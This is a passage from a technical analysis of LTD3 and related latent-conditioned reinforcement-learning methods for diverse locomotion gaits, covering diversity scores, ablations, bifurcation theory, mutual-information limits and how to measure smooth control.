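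The score also depends on how many policies are compared. Three policies that are each one length scale from the others score 0.343, and five score 0.082. Osa and colleagues drew values of z uniformly from [−1, 1] and compared the resulting policies, but they don't report how many values they drew. The number was probably small, because if behaviour changes smoothly with z, a large sample would contain many nearly identical policies and its score would be close to zero.

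Their formula for the list of actions is also ambiguous. It can be read as a single average action for each policy, but that reading can't produce their results. Two average actions, each with six torques between −1 and 1, are at most 4.9 apart, which limits the score to 0.0024 at the length scale of 100 they used for the walker. The lists must therefore cover many states, as in the original definition. With 10,000 states, for example, two walkers would be one length scale apart if their torques typically differed by about 0.4.

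The ant experiments used a length scale of 1,000 instead of 100, and the bodies have different numbers of joints. The scores are therefore useful for ranking methods on the same body, but an ant's 0.46 can't be compared directly with a walker's 0.79.

### Scores on the five bodies

The table gives the mean score for each method. The figures after the ± sign appear to be standard deviations over the five seeds.

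| Body | LTD3 | SMERL | SAC-DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Hopper | 0.63 ± 0.33 | 0.08 ± 0.09 | below 0.01 |
| Humanoid | 0.20 ± 0.22 | 0.44 ± 0.12 | below 0.01 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.68 ± 0.26 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Ant | 0.46 ± 0.37 | below 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.08 |

LTD3 scored highest on every body except the humanoid. Its lead over SMERL was large on the hopper, half-cheetah and ant. On the walker, the lead was 0.13, which could easily be chance with five runs per method and spreads of about 0.15. SAC-DIAYN scored close to zero on every body, so its z had almost no effect on the actions.

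The variation between runs matters to anyone who plans to train a single agent. On the ant, LTD3's scores have a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so some runs gave far less choice than others. On the humanoid, the standard deviation exceeds the mean, and at least one of the five runs must have scored about 0.1 or lower.

LTD3 learned varied gaits and still needed fewer steps than SMERL to reach a given return, even without counting the separate run that SMERL needs to estimate the optimal return. On the walker, SAC-DIAYN learned slightly faster than LTD3 but in effect learned only one gait. Osa and colleagues also trained LTD3 with latent inputs of one continuous dimension, of 5 or 25 categorical values, and of both types mixed, and found that a larger latent input did not necessarily slow learning. On the humanoid, returns varied less between runs with two continuous dimensions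 than with one.

### Why SMERL scored higher on the humanoid

SMERL's humanoid scored 0.44 and LTD3's scored 0.20, but SMERL's return was much lower, and Osa and colleagues report that its humanoid did not walk in any meaningful way. The score measures only how much the actions differ, so a humanoid that falls in a different direction for each value of z can score as high as one with several good gaits.

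It is unclear where SMERL's variety came from. If the humanoid's return was below SMERL's threshold, it received no diversity reward, and the differences between values of z may come from poor training. Alternatively, the SAC agent's return may have set a low threshold. A humanoid that only stands earns about 5,000 points in 1,000 steps, before penalties. With SMERL's margin of 10 percent, standing would meet the threshold if SAC's best return was below about 5,550.

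In either case, SMERL's 0.44 is not evidence of useful choice. LTD3's 0.20 is also weak, and is its lowest score on any body. The humanoid has the most complex body of the five, so it most resembles the machines for which a choice of gaits would be most useful.

### Raising the diversity weight

To test whether SAC-DIAYN scored near zero only because its diversity reward was too small, Osa and colleagues trained it with that reward weighted at 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. On the walker, the score rose from 0.010 at a weight of 0.5 to 0.035 at 1 and 0.090 at 2, still far below LTD3's 0.79. At 2, the gait varied somewhat with z, but learning was slower. At 5, the agent never reached a high return. At the higher weights, the walker fell over immediately for some of the pictured values of z.

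The falls may result from the missing −log p(z) term in the diversity reward. Before the posterior model has learned anything, the best it can output is a Gaussian about as wide as the prior. The average of log q is then −0.87 for each latent dimension, or −1.74 for two. A walker at full speed earns at most 3 points a step from the task, so its total reward depends on the diversity reward's weight as follows.

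| Weight | Diversity score | Total reward per step at full speed if z can't be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.090 | −0.48 |
| 5 | not reported | −5.70 |

At weights of 2 and 5, an agent whose z is still unrecognisable loses points on every step, so it scores highest by falling at once. If −log p(z) were included, the total at full speed would be positive at all four weights.

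When z is categorical with 25 values, the chance-level penalty of 3.2 points makes the total at full speed negative at weights of 1 and 2 but not at 0.5. When Osa and colleagues later tested these agents on walkers with altered legs, those trained at 0.5 earned averages of 390 to 726 points, while those trained at 1 and 2 earned between −1 and about 4. The missing term would produce this pattern. If the code followed the printed formula, the sweep shows that this version of SAC-DIAYN can't match LTD3, but it doesn't rule out a weighted sum with the correct constant.

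### Separating the objective from the training route

LTD3 differs from SAC-DIAYN in its base algorithm, the inputs to its posterior model and the path that model's gradient takes. To separate the effects of these changes, Osa and colleagues trained two intermediate versions. Both are based on TD3 and use the diversity term as a reward that the critic learns to predict. TD3-DIAYN-S infers z from the state alone, while TD3-DIAYN-SA also uses the action.

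| Body | TD3-DIAYN-S | TD3-DIAYN-SA | LTD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.35 ± 0.29 | 0.24 ± 0.25 | 0.79 ± 0.15 |
| Hopper | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.21 ± 0.19 | 0.63 ± 0.33 |
| Humanoid | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.20 ± 0.22 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.40 ± 0.19 | 0.50 ± 0.27 | 0.68 ± 0.26 |
| Ant | 0.29 ± 0.19 | 0.37 ± 0.33 | 0.46 ± 0.37 |

Adding the action to the posterior model's input made little difference. The score rose by about 0.1 on the hopper, the half-cheetah and the ant, and fell by about 0.1 on the walker. All these changes are smaller than the spread between runs. Osa and colleagues conclude from the mixed results that the value of including actions depends on the task.

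The direct gradient appears to matter more. TD3-DIAYN-SA and LTD3 give their posterior models the same inputs, but LTD3 scored 0.55 higher on the walker and 0.42 higher on the hopper. Its gains on the half-cheetah and the ant were small compared with the spread. On the hopper and the walker, both intermediate versions reached average returns similar to LTD3's, but their returns varied much more from run to run.

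Osa and colleagues conclude that good performance requires both the action input and the direct gradient. The direct gradient requires the action input, but the scores don't show that the action input helps in any other way. LTD3's importance weights may also account for part of the gain.

The base algorithm seems to have had a large effect too. SAC-DIAYN and TD3-DIAYN-S both reward the policy when the state reveals z, but SAC-DIAYN scored 0.01 on the walker and below 0.01 on the half-cheetah, while TD3-DIAYN-S scored 0.35 and 0.40. This supports Osa and colleagues' choice of a deterministic policy. However, they don't give the diversity weight for the TD3 versions, and a different weight could explain part of the gap.

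### What happens to the gait as z changes

To see what z controlled, Osa and colleagues ran latent sweeps, changing z while keeping everything else fixed. They showed images of the hopper and the walker at the same moments in each run.

The hopper has a single leg with two joints, called knees in the paper. With a two-dimensional continuous z, one dimension controlled the lower knee and the other the upper knee.

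| | z0 = −0.9 | z0 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| z1 = 0.9 | Lower knee bent, upper knee straight | Both knees straight |
| z1 = −0.9 | Both knees bent | Lower knee straight, upper knee bent |

A user could therefore set the two knees separately, although nobody had told the agent to assign one dimension to each. Mutual information would be just as high if each dimension changed both knees, as long as an observer could still work out z. Another training run might therefore produce dimensions that are harder to describe.

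The second dimension changed how many legs the walker used, so that it hopped on one leg at z1 = 0.9 and walked on two at z1 = −0.9. The first dimension changed the posture of one leg, which was bent at z0 = −0.9 and stretched at the other end of the range. Osa and colleagues describe the change across the grid of values as continuous. They made the same grid for SAC-DIAYN and saw no clear difference between its gaits, which is consistent with its score of 0.01.

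The change from hopping to walking is the more surprising result. A knee can bend by any amount, but a foot either touches the ground or doesn't, so the second foot has to start touching it at some value of z.

In another experiment, Osa and colleagues gave the hopper a latent input with one continuous dimension and one categorical variable with three values. Changing the category altered the gait abruptly. Within every category, the continuous dimension still adjusted the angle of the upper joint gradually. A user could therefore pick one of three gaits and then fine-tune it.

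The pictured gaits differ in speed. After the same number of steps, the hopper had reached different positions at different values of z, which Osa and colleagues attribute to differences in speed. Someone who picks a gait by its posture may therefore also get a slightly faster or slower one.

### How far the evidence supports smooth control

The evidence for smoothness is mainly still frames. The hopper pictures are labelled with two different seeds, one for the two-dimensional input and another for the mixed input. Osa and colleagues don't show the same sweep for all five seeds, so it is unclear how often a run produces such orderly control. The frames also cover only a limited number of input values, so there could be a sudden change between two of them.

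The project page for the first version of the study, *Discovering Diverse Solutions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osa, Tangkaratt and Sugiyama, 2021), lists one moving demonstration of a gradual change in hopping style and another of a change from two-legged walking to one-legged hopping. These are better evidence of a gradual transition than separate frames, but they are still chosen examples.

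A direct test would plot a feature of the gait, such as the average knee angle or the share of time each foot spends on the ground, against many values of z. Li, Calandra and colleagues (2020) made a similar plot in *Planning in Learned Latent Action Spaces for Generalizable Legged Locomotion*. They trained a network to imitate 50 expert gaits, sampled its two-dimensional latent space, and drew the path the robot's centre of mass followed at each point. Nearby values usually produced similar paths. The LTD3 study has no comparable measurement. It also doesn't report the return at each value of z, so some values could work badly even if the average return is good.

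The diversity score doesn't depend on which value of z produces which gait. Randomly reassigning the same gaits to those values would leave the determinant unchanged, even though neighbouring values would no longer produce similar gaits. A high score therefore shows that the gaits in the sample differ, but not that a user can move smoothly between them.

The choice of score may also favour LTD3, because the score measures how far apart the actions are for different values of z, and LTD3's information update tends to push those actions apart. SMERL and SAC-DIAYN instead reward differences in states. Osa and colleagues report no score based on posture or foot contact.

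Timing may add to the problem. They describe each policy's list of actions as coming from the states that policy visits. If they compared the lists step by step, two walkers with the same gait but half a stride out of phase would look very different. The comparison would be fairer if every policy chose actions for one shared set of states, which is how Parker-Holder and colleagues define the measure.

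Later work gives some further evidence that the gaits varied. Osa and Harada trained policies with LTD3 and ran them at random values of z to create recordings for their offline method. They kept the speed cap but removed the values of z from the recordings. Their algorithm still recovered several visibly different ways for the hopper to move, so the recordings must have contained distinct gaits. However, the two studies share an author and simulated tasks, so this check is not fully independent.

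### Measured control of a trotting robot

Stronger evidence of continuous control comes from a real four-legged robot, although its training was very different. In *VAE-Loco*, Mitchell, Merkt and colleagues (2022) trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a small set of latent numbers and reconstructs the motion from them. The data came from a simulated ANYmal robot that walked in various directions but always with the same trot. Each foot swing lasted 500 milliseconds and rose 10 centimetres, and all four feet then stayed on the ground for 75 milliseconds. The training used no reward for the task or for diversity.

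To find out what the latent numbers meant, they fed a wave into each one in turn and watched the resulting motion. A wave in one particular dimension made the robot take steps. They then replaced that dimension with a signal of the form A sin³(φ), which an operator could adjust while the robot walked:

- The height of the wave, A, set how high the feet rose.
- The period of the wave set the cadence, or how quickly the robot stepped.
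- A pause at zero between waves set how long all four feet stayed on the ground.

On the real robot, the swing time ranged from 125 to 312.5 milliseconds, and the time with all feet on the ground from about 19 to 325. All these swing times were shorter than the single value in the training data. The robot could also change its stepping rate within a step, from four steps per second as a foot left the ground to eight as it landed. The same network controlled a newer ANYmal that weighed 50 kilograms instead of 35, without retraining, after Mitchell and colleagues rescaled the torques and updated the separate controller that carries out the planned motion.

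The user controls the agent by changing the shape of a cycle that the latent value follows during each step. In LTD3, the latent value stays fixed for an episode.

The alignment between the controls and the latent dimensions also depended on training the network to predict which feet were touching the ground. When Mitchell and colleagues stopped this prediction from shaping the latent space, the boundaries between phases of the trot became blurred and tilted by about 30 degrees. The operator's signal would then have needed a matching rotation to control step height and step length independently.

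Mitchell and colleagues measured the settings on a real robot, so their evidence of gradual control is firmer than Osa and colleagues' pictures. But they showed a narrower range of behaviour. Their robot always moved its feet in the order of a trot and walked only on flat ground, and they expect any other order of steps to require training a new network. LTD3's walker changed from using two legs to one within a single network, but only in simulation.

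## Why behaviour changes smoothly in some places and jumps in others

In Osa and colleagues' pictures, the bend in the hopper's knees changes gradually with a continuous latent input, while its gait switches abruptly with a categorical one. "Smooth" can mean three things. The action in a given state may change gradually with the latent input z, the gait the agent settles into may change gradually, or the return may stay high at every value of z between two good gaits. An ordinary neural network guarantees only that the action changes gradually.

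### What the network guarantees

A policy network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes them through simple functions such as max(0, x). Each operation is continuous, so the network is too. In any one state, a small enough change in z therefore changes the torques by as little as the user likes.

The change can still be very steep. A network with large weights could change a knee torque from −1 to 1 as z goes from 0.50 to 0.51. A user who moves z in steps of 0.1 would see a jump.

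Continuity does not make behaviour change smoothly between the categories of a categorical input. Such an input usually has one number per category, 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others. Training uses only those combinations, so the agent never practises anything in between, and the gaits for two categories can differ by any amount. A user could enter one half for each of two categories, but the agent was not trained to produce a sensible gait from that input.

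A gait results from many actions, each of which affects the states that follow. A small difference in torque may therefore die out or grow. For example, a foot might just clear the ground at one value of z and catch it at a neighbouring value, and the next steps would then be quite different.

### How a continuous rule can produce a sudden switch

A single equation is enough to show the effect:

dx/dt = z + x − x³.

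Here x could stand for a posture, such as how far a body leans, and the equation gives the speed at which x changes. That speed varies smoothly with z, since at any fixed x, raising z by 0.01 raises the speed by exactly 0.01.

The posture x comes to rest when its speed is zero, which happens when z = x³ − x. If z is between about −0.385 and 0.385 (exactly ±2/(3√3)), this equation has three solutions. The outer two are stable, so x returns to them after a small push. The middle one is unstable and separates the starting points that lead to one stable posture from those that lead to the other. Outside this range, the equation has only one solution.

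Suppose that every episode starts at x = −1.

| z | Final value of x |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 |
| 0.20 | −0.879 |
| 0.38 | −0.630 |
| 0.39 | 1.156 |

Raising z from 0 to 0.38 moves the final posture by 0.37, but raising it from 0.38 to 0.39 moves it by 1.79. By then the stable posture on the negative side has disappeared, so x moves to the one on the positive side. This is a bifurcation, a change in which a small adjustment to a parameter creates or destroys a settled behaviour.

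The value of z at which the posture switches also depends on the starting point. For episodes that start at x = −0.3, it is 0.273 instead of 0.385. If a user slowly raises and then lowers z during a single run, the posture switches at 0.385 on the way up and at −0.385 on the way down. Between those values, the same z can produce either posture. LTD3 keeps z fixed for an episode, but the body's starting pose could still affect which gait it settles into.

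Short episodes can hide a switch. At z = 1, x takes about 2 units of time to get from −1 to 1. At z = 0.386, just past the threshold, it takes about 72, because x moves very slowly near where the resting point used to be. An observer who stopped the run there after 20 units would conclude that the posture had not switched.

New behaviour can also appear without a jump. Let r be the size of a swinging motion, with

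dr/dt = (z − r²) × r.

When z is zero or below, any swing dies out. When z is positive, the swing settles at a size of √z, which is 0.1 at z = 0.01 and 0.5 at z = 0.25. As z rises past zero, the agent therefore goes from standing still to swinging without a jump in the size of the swing.

LTD3's walker hops on one leg at some settings and walks on two at others, but the published frames don't show whether the change is smooth or abrupt. As the setting changes, the second foot might first brush the ground and then gradually carry more weight, or it might start taking full steps at some threshold.

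### A policy designed to avoid sudden switches

Stölzle, Rusch and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Move in Rhythm*, designed a policy in which such a switch can't occur. It has the form dx/dt = f(x; z), where x is the robot's position and f gives the velocity it should follow. An invertible network first maps x into a simpler space, where every starting point except the exact centre leads to the same circular cycle of fixed radius. The input z changes only the mapping. Every value of z therefore has exactly one repeating motion that attracts the robot, and changing z reshapes this motion without creating or destroying it.

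The policy learns by imitating demonstrations, and the designers assign a value of z to each one. In one experiment, the policy for a turtle-shaped robot learned from only two demonstrations, forward and reverse swimming, and it blended one into the other as z changed.

Even so, ruling out bifurcations was not enough to make the intermediate settings useful. Stölzle and colleagues needed an extra training term to make the motions between the demonstrations vary smoothly, and a comparison with a policy trained without that term confirmed that it helped. Their guarantee also covers only the velocities that the policy outputs, which the real turtle robot could not follow exactly at high speed because of its motor limits.

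LTD3 has neither safeguard. Any smoothness in its gaits has to come from the body's physics, the network and the training objective.

### Gaits that belong to separate families

A different problem arises when the good behaviours fall into separate groups. Suppose an agent on flat ground has to pass a tree, on either the left or the right. Let y(z) be its sideways position relative to the tree when it gets there, with y = −1 metre at z = −1 and y = 1 metre at z = 1. If y changes continuously with z, then y must equal 0 for some z between −1 and 1, and at that z the agent walks into the tree.

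The argument applies to any continuous z. A continuous range of inputs gives a continuous range of behaviours, so if bad gaits separate two families of good ones, z can't cover both families without also covering some bad gaits. Giving z a second dimension doesn't remove the problem, because a strip of settings that cause crashes would still separate the settings for left and right. The only ways to avoid the bad gaits are to stay within one family or to change the behaviour abruptly.

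Training can make the bad strip very narrow. If the tree is 0.4 metres wide and y changes by 1 metre per unit of z, one-fifth of all settings lead to a crash. If y changes by 20 metres per unit near the middle, only 1 percent do. Training on average return favours the steeper change because fewer random draws of z then fail. The result looks like a jump to a user, but the agent still fails at a few settings, which an ordinary sweep could easily miss.

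Whether two families are separate depends on how much room the agent has to move. A flying agent could go over the tree, and a series of safe paths would then connect left to right. *From Noise to Control* (2026) reports that a robot arm avoided collisions on every tested path between distant groups of reaching styles around an obstacle, which suggests that good motions connected those styles.

In a plane, the policy from Stölzle and colleagues can't trace a clockwise loop at one value of z and an anticlockwise loop at another. A mapping that stays invertible while it changes continuously can stretch or bend the loop but can't turn it into its mirror image. With three or more joints, the loop can turn over through the extra dimension.

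A mixed input suits this situation well because the categorical part can select a family and the continuous part can adjust the gait within it. Osa and colleagues' hopper with a mixed input behaved this way, although nobody has shown that its three gaits were separate families.

### Why mutual information can discourage in-between behaviour

The training objective can also favour jumps. Suppose an agent can spend its time in a left room or a right room, and an observer sees which room it is in at one random moment. The input z is uniform on [−1, 1].

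If the agent always goes left when z is negative and right when it is positive, a user can tell which half of the range z came from by seeing once which way the agent goes. The mutual information is log 2 = 0.693 nats. If the share of time spent on the right instead rises evenly from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 1, the mutual information is only 0.193 nats, less than a third as much, even though this gives the user finer control over how the agent divides its time.

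In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) considered agents that maximize I(s; z), the mutual information between states and the latent input, in a world with a finite number of states, |S|. They proved that such an agent learns at most |S| distinct skills, provided that a regularity condition holds. Any further values of z duplicate skills it already has.

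The proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. This gives |S| numbers that add up to 1, which define a point. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, called a polytope. The argument then has three steps:

1. The mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each skill's point and the average of all the skills' points. Replacing a skill inside the polytope with skills at the corners increases it, so the best skills are all at corners.
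2. At the optimum, all skills in use have the same divergence from the average point. If one were closer to the average than another, shifting probability to the more distant one would increase the mutual information.
3. The average point has |S| − 1 free coordinates, and the common divergence is one more unknown. Each skill adds one equation, so |S| skills generally determine all the unknowns. Another skill would fit only by coincidence.

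The regularity condition rules out that coincidence, which would require more than |S| corners to have exactly the same divergence from one central point. Even if it happened, the extra skills would add no information, because some set of at most |S| of the skills would have the same average point. Every skill has the same divergence from that point, so the mutual information would be unchanged.

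The limit is low compared with the number of possible behaviours. A world with ten states and two actions can have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, but the agent learns at most ten skills. It can also learn fewer skills than the limit allows. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine show a world with three states in which the agent learns only two skills. If the objective also includes actions, as in LTD3, the same reasoning gives a limit of |S| × |A|, where |A| is the number of actions.

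### Does the limit contradict LTD3?

Osa and colleagues write that LTD3 learns an infinite set of diverse solutions. The theorem seems to rule this out, but its assumptions don't match their experiments.

The most important one is the finite number of states. The walker's state consists of 17 real numbers, so the limit doesn't apply to it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with continuous states in which every value of z between 0 and 1 sends the agent to a different place, where it stays. With K such places, the mutual information is γ log K. With a continuous range of places, the mutual information has no upper limit, and every value of z is a distinct skill.

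They also prove that, when the maximum is finite and an agent attains it, almost every skill is still an extreme point, meaning that its pattern of visits isn't a mixture of two others. Extreme points can be isolated, like the corners of a square, or form a continuous curve, like the edge of a disc. The skills of an agent that can walk in any compass direction resemble the edge of the disc, because walking north-east isn't the same as walking north in half the episodes and east in the rest. Optimal skills can therefore form smooth families when states are continuous, but they don't always do so.

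A second assumption is that the algorithm can adjust how often it uses each skill. LTD3 instead draws z from a fixed uniform distribution. Ji and colleagues show that fixing the distribution doesn't change the maximum if z is continuous, because the policy can divide the range of z into intervals of any size and use one skill in each.

In one example, an agent with two skills gets the most information, 0.223 nats, by using one skill 40 percent of the time. With two equally likely categories, it gets at most 0.216 nats. With a continuous z, the agent could use the first skill for all values from −1 to −0.2 and the second for the rest, so that it again uses the first skill 40 percent of the time. Behaviour would then be constant within each interval and jump at −0.2. A real network can't jump, but it can approximate the jump with a steep slope.

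The theorem also leaves out the task reward. Adding it changes which skills the agent learns, but the limit on the number of skills is still |S|. If the objective is the return plus α times I(s; z), all skills in use must have the same value of return plus α times divergence. This again gives one equation per skill, with the same number of unknowns.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine also acknowledge that the theorem assumes each skill can have its own parameters, whereas in a real latent-conditioned policy all skills share one network. The network's limited flexibility could make some points in the polytope unreachable or split the polytope in two.

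If the walker's knee torque in some state is 0.1 at z = −1 and 0.2 at z = 1, a shared network that is continuous in z also produces every torque in between, so it contains infinitely many different policies. The claim that a network contains infinitely many policies is therefore true of almost any network that responds to a continuous z.

The number of settings an observer could tell apart is more informative. Mutual information of I nats is equivalent to exp(I) perfectly distinguishable settings. If the posterior model estimates a one-dimensional z with a typical error of 0.1, the bound of 1.58 nats corresponds to about 5 settings. Two dimensions with the same error correspond to about 23. This number can't be calculated from the diversity scores in the LTD3 paper.

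### When a smooth spread costs little

Jumps can be optimal even if the behaviour itself is continuous, and an old problem in communication theory shows when. A sender picks a number X between −A and A, and the receiver sees X plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sender must choose how often to use each value so as to convey as much information as possible.

J. G. Smith proved in 1971 that the best choice uses only a finite number of values in the range from −A to A. Wang, Barletta and Dytso (2025) describe later results in *An Improved Lower Bound on Cardinality of Support*. Up to A ≈ 1.665, the best choice uses only −A and A, equally often. From there to A ≈ 2.786, it also uses 0. More values appear as A grows further.

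For a latent-conditioned policy, X could be a knee angle, and the noise could be whatever prevents an observer from reading the intended angle exactly. Suppose the knee can move 30 degrees either way from its middle. With noise of 20 degrees, A is 1.5, and the most informative policy uses only the two extreme angles. With noise of 12 degrees, A is 2.5, and the most informative policy uses three angles. If z is uniform and continuous, the knee angle would therefore stay constant over long stretches of z and jump between them.

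The advantage of jumping depends on the noise. The next table compares the best arrangement with an even spread, in which the angle changes in proportion to z. The figures for the two larger ranges are bounds from Wang and colleagues.

| A | Separate values in the best arrangement | Information from the best arrangement | Information from an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.53 nats | at most 0.28 nats |
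| 10 | at least 5 | at most 1.76 nats | at least 1.60 nats |
| 100 | at least 49 | at most 3.90 nats | at least 3.88 nats |

At A = 1.5, a smooth policy loses almost half of the available information. At A = 10, it loses at most 0.17 nats, and at A = 100, at most 0.02 nats. The best arrangement still has gaps, but creating them would add very little information.

This suggests why one network might change smoothly in some respects and abruptly in others. A feature can vary smoothly and lose almost no information about z if it has a wide range and the posterior model can distinguish its values precisely. A feature with a narrow range, or one that changes a lot within each stride for other reasons, conveys more about z if it stays at its extremes. LTD3's deterministic policy adds no randomness to the actions, which should reduce the noise. Some uncertainty remains because the posterior model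 receives one state and action at a time, and similar pairs can occur at different values of z. The analogy is loose, since a gait has many features at once and the task reward restricts them all.

### Why a Gaussian posterior model favours order

When z is continuous, LTD3 models the posterior as a Gaussian, which has a single peak. The lower bound based on this model favours orderly behaviour more than the true mutual information does.

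Let z be uniform on [−1, 1], so that H(z) = log 2 = 0.693 nats. Suppose the agent hops when z is negative and walks when it is positive. An observer can then infer from the gait which half of the range z is in, so the true mutual information is 0.693 nats.

After a hop, the best Gaussian is centred at −0.5 and has variance 1/12, the variance of a uniform variable on an interval of length 1. For a Gaussian q with the correct mean and variance σ², the average of log q is −½ log(2πeσ²), which here is −0.176. The bound is therefore 0.693 − 0.176 = 0.517 nats. This is below the true value because a Gaussian fits a uniform distribution poorly.

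If the range is instead divided into four equal intervals, and the agent hops in the first and third and walks in the second and fourth, the gait still rules out exactly half of the range, so the true mutual information is still 0.693 nats. But when the agent hops, z may now be either between −1 and −0.5 or between 0 and 0.5. The best single Gaussian has to cover both intervals, which raises its variance to 0.271. The average of log q drops to −0.766, and the bound falls to −0.07.

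| How the gait depends on z | True mutual information | Bound with the best Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| The same gait everywhere | 0 | −0.18 |
| Two gaits, alternating over four intervals | 0.693 | −0.07 |
| Two gaits, one in each half | 0.693 | 0.52 |
| Four gaits, one in each quarter | 1.386 | 1.21 |

The bound is only 0.10 nats higher for the alternating arrangement than for a policy that ignores z, but 0.69 nats higher for the orderly one. Training on this bound therefore strongly favours keeping each gait in a single unbroken interval, even though the true mutual information is the same for both arrangements.

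The same calculation shows why similar gaits should end up next to each other. Suppose there are four gaits, two kinds of hop and two kinds of walk, and the posterior model can't distinguish the two hops or the two walks. If the two hops occupy neighbouring quarters of the range, the bound is 0.52. If hops and walks alternate, it is −0.07. When the model is likely to confuse two gaits, the confusion lowers the bound less if they are close together in z.

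The last row of the table also shows an advantage for gradual change. Each doubling of the number of distinguishable gaits adds 0.69 nats, as long as each gait has its own interval. Dividing the range more finely brings the gait closer to changing continuously, until the posterior model can no longer distinguish neighbouring gaits.

A softmax posterior model for a categorical z creates no such order. It assigns a separate probability to each category, so swapping the gaits of any two categories leaves the best possible bound unchanged. With a continuous z, a more flexible posterior model would also weaken the preference for order. If the model had two peaks instead of one, it could place one on each of the two intervals where the agent hops, and the alternating arrangement would then score about 0.52 too.

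The gradual and abrupt gait changes that Osa and colleagues found may therefore reflect the posterior models they chose as much as the physics of hopping. Training LTD3 with a different posterior model for a continuous z would test this explanation, but they didn't do so.

### How to measure smoothness

Many reports of smooth control rely on qualitative observation of the agent. For example, *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that moving between two latent values gradually changed a movement's direction or speed.

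Adalibieke, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDexTrack*, made a measurement instead. Their controller moves a robot arm and hand to manipulate objects, and it receives a latent input of 64 numbers that represents the object's shape. A second network adjusts this input during the task, and in their examples it works like a knob for how far the hand opens. To test whether the knob turns smoothly, they took 1,000 observations from 200 motions that the controller had not trained on. For each one, they changed the latent input by a small amount ε, kept everything else fixed, and calculated

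ρ = ‖Δa‖ / ε,

where ‖Δa‖ is the size of the resulting change in the action. The ratio stayed bounded, and they concluded that nearby latent values lead to nearby actions.

The size of the ratio between the change in action and the change in z matters more than whether it is bounded, because it is bounded in any standard network with finite weights. A torque that goes from −1 to 1 as z changes by 0.01 has a ratio of 200, which is bounded but would feel like a switch. Measuring the ratio along random directions can also make a steep response look gentle. In 64 dimensions, a random change in z typically has only one-eighth of its length along any particular direction, so a steep response in that direction would look about eight times gentler.

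The test suits Adalibieke and colleagues' controller fairly well because that controller's latent input can change at every step. In LTD3, z stays fixed for an episode, so the test covers only the action and not the gait. The equation dx/dt = z + x − x³ shows how much a test of the action alone can miss. In the table, dx/dt is the action and every run starts at x = −1.

| Change in z | Change in action ÷ change in z | Change in final posture ÷ change in z |
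|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.38 to 0.39 | 1 | 179 |
| 0.3825 to 0.3875 | 1 | 354 |

The action ratio is 1 everywhere, including at the switch, so only the posture ratio shows the jump. Comparing the last two rows confirms the jump. Halving the step in z leaves the ratio roughly the same where behaviour is smooth, but doubles it at a jump, because the change in behaviour stays the same size.

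The same test would work for features of the walker's gait. If a feature changed sharply between neighbouring values of z, an experimenter would test values between them. At each value, the experimenter would start the walker from several poses, in case two gaits are stable at the same z, and run episodes long enough for the gait to settle.

Average return can decline smoothly even if each run fails suddenly, so return should be measured separately from behaviour. *CLAW* (2026) gradually replaced the latent actions of a policy trained to collect wood with random ones. Performance declined smoothly, and the paper took this as a sign that neighbouring latent values lead to similar behaviour. But if every run collapsed at its own threshold, and the thresholds were evenly spread, the average would also decline smoothly, in a straight line.

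An average over z can hide failures in the same way. If a walker earns 3,000 points at 95 percent of settings but falls over and earns 500 at the other 5 percent, its average return is 2,875, which looks like the score of a slightly inefficient walker. The lowest return over the range and the share of settings with returns below an acceptable level would both reveal the falls.

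## Why high mutual information can leave gaits looking alike

Mutual information depends on how reliably behaviour reveals z, not on how much the behaviours differ. Suppose z has two equally likely values, and a robot stands slightly lower at one than at the other. Its height also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre.

| Difference in height | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
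| 2 millimetres | 0.337 nats |
| 1 centimetre | 0.693 nats |
| 50 centimetres | 0.693 nats |

When the two postures differ by 1 centimetre, an observer who can measure accurately can almost always tell them apart, so the mutual information is effectively at its maximum of log 2. A robot that hops at one latent value and walks at the other gets the same score.

*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) traces this to a general property of mutual information, which stays the same under any transformation of the states that can be undone, such as multiplying every joint angle by 100. If a knee bends by 0.01z radians, the posterior model can recover z by multiplying the angle by 100, just as it can multiply by 2 if the knee bends by 0.5z radians.

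With a continuous z, training can keep raising the mutual information by reducing noise instead of widening the range of movement, and holding still is an easy way to reduce noise. With a categorical z, the incentive to raise it soon becomes very small. Once the posterior model gives the correct category a probability of 0.99, log q can rise by only another 0.01. *SCALAR* (2026) cites this saturation as a reason skills often differ only subtly.

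Park, Choi and colleagues expect training to settle on whichever differences are easiest to learn, which for a legged body are usually differences in posture. In their tests on a simulated ant and half-cheetah, the first and last states of an episode were closer together after training with DIAYN than under a policy that acted at random. The half-cheetah's skills also became less useful for jumping hurdles as skill training continued.

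LTD3's walker can't gain from standing still in the same way, because it would lose two-thirds of its task reward. But the task reward still favours small differences between gaits, because a slight change to a good gait barely lowers the return, whereas a second gait may perform badly for a long time before it improves.

### How a twitch can carry the latent input

LTD3's posterior model receives the action as well as the state, which allows even smaller signals. Suppose the policy has learned one good gait, μ₀(s), and adds a small torque at one ankle:

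ankle torque = μ₀(s) + 0.01z.

A posterior model that has learned μ₀ can recover z exactly by subtracting μ₀ from the torque and multiplying the remainder by 100. As z goes from −1 to 1, the torque changes by only 0.02, or 1 percent of its full range, and a person watching the walker would probably not notice the change. The policy could also add the torque as a small twitch at one point in every stride, where the model could then recover z.

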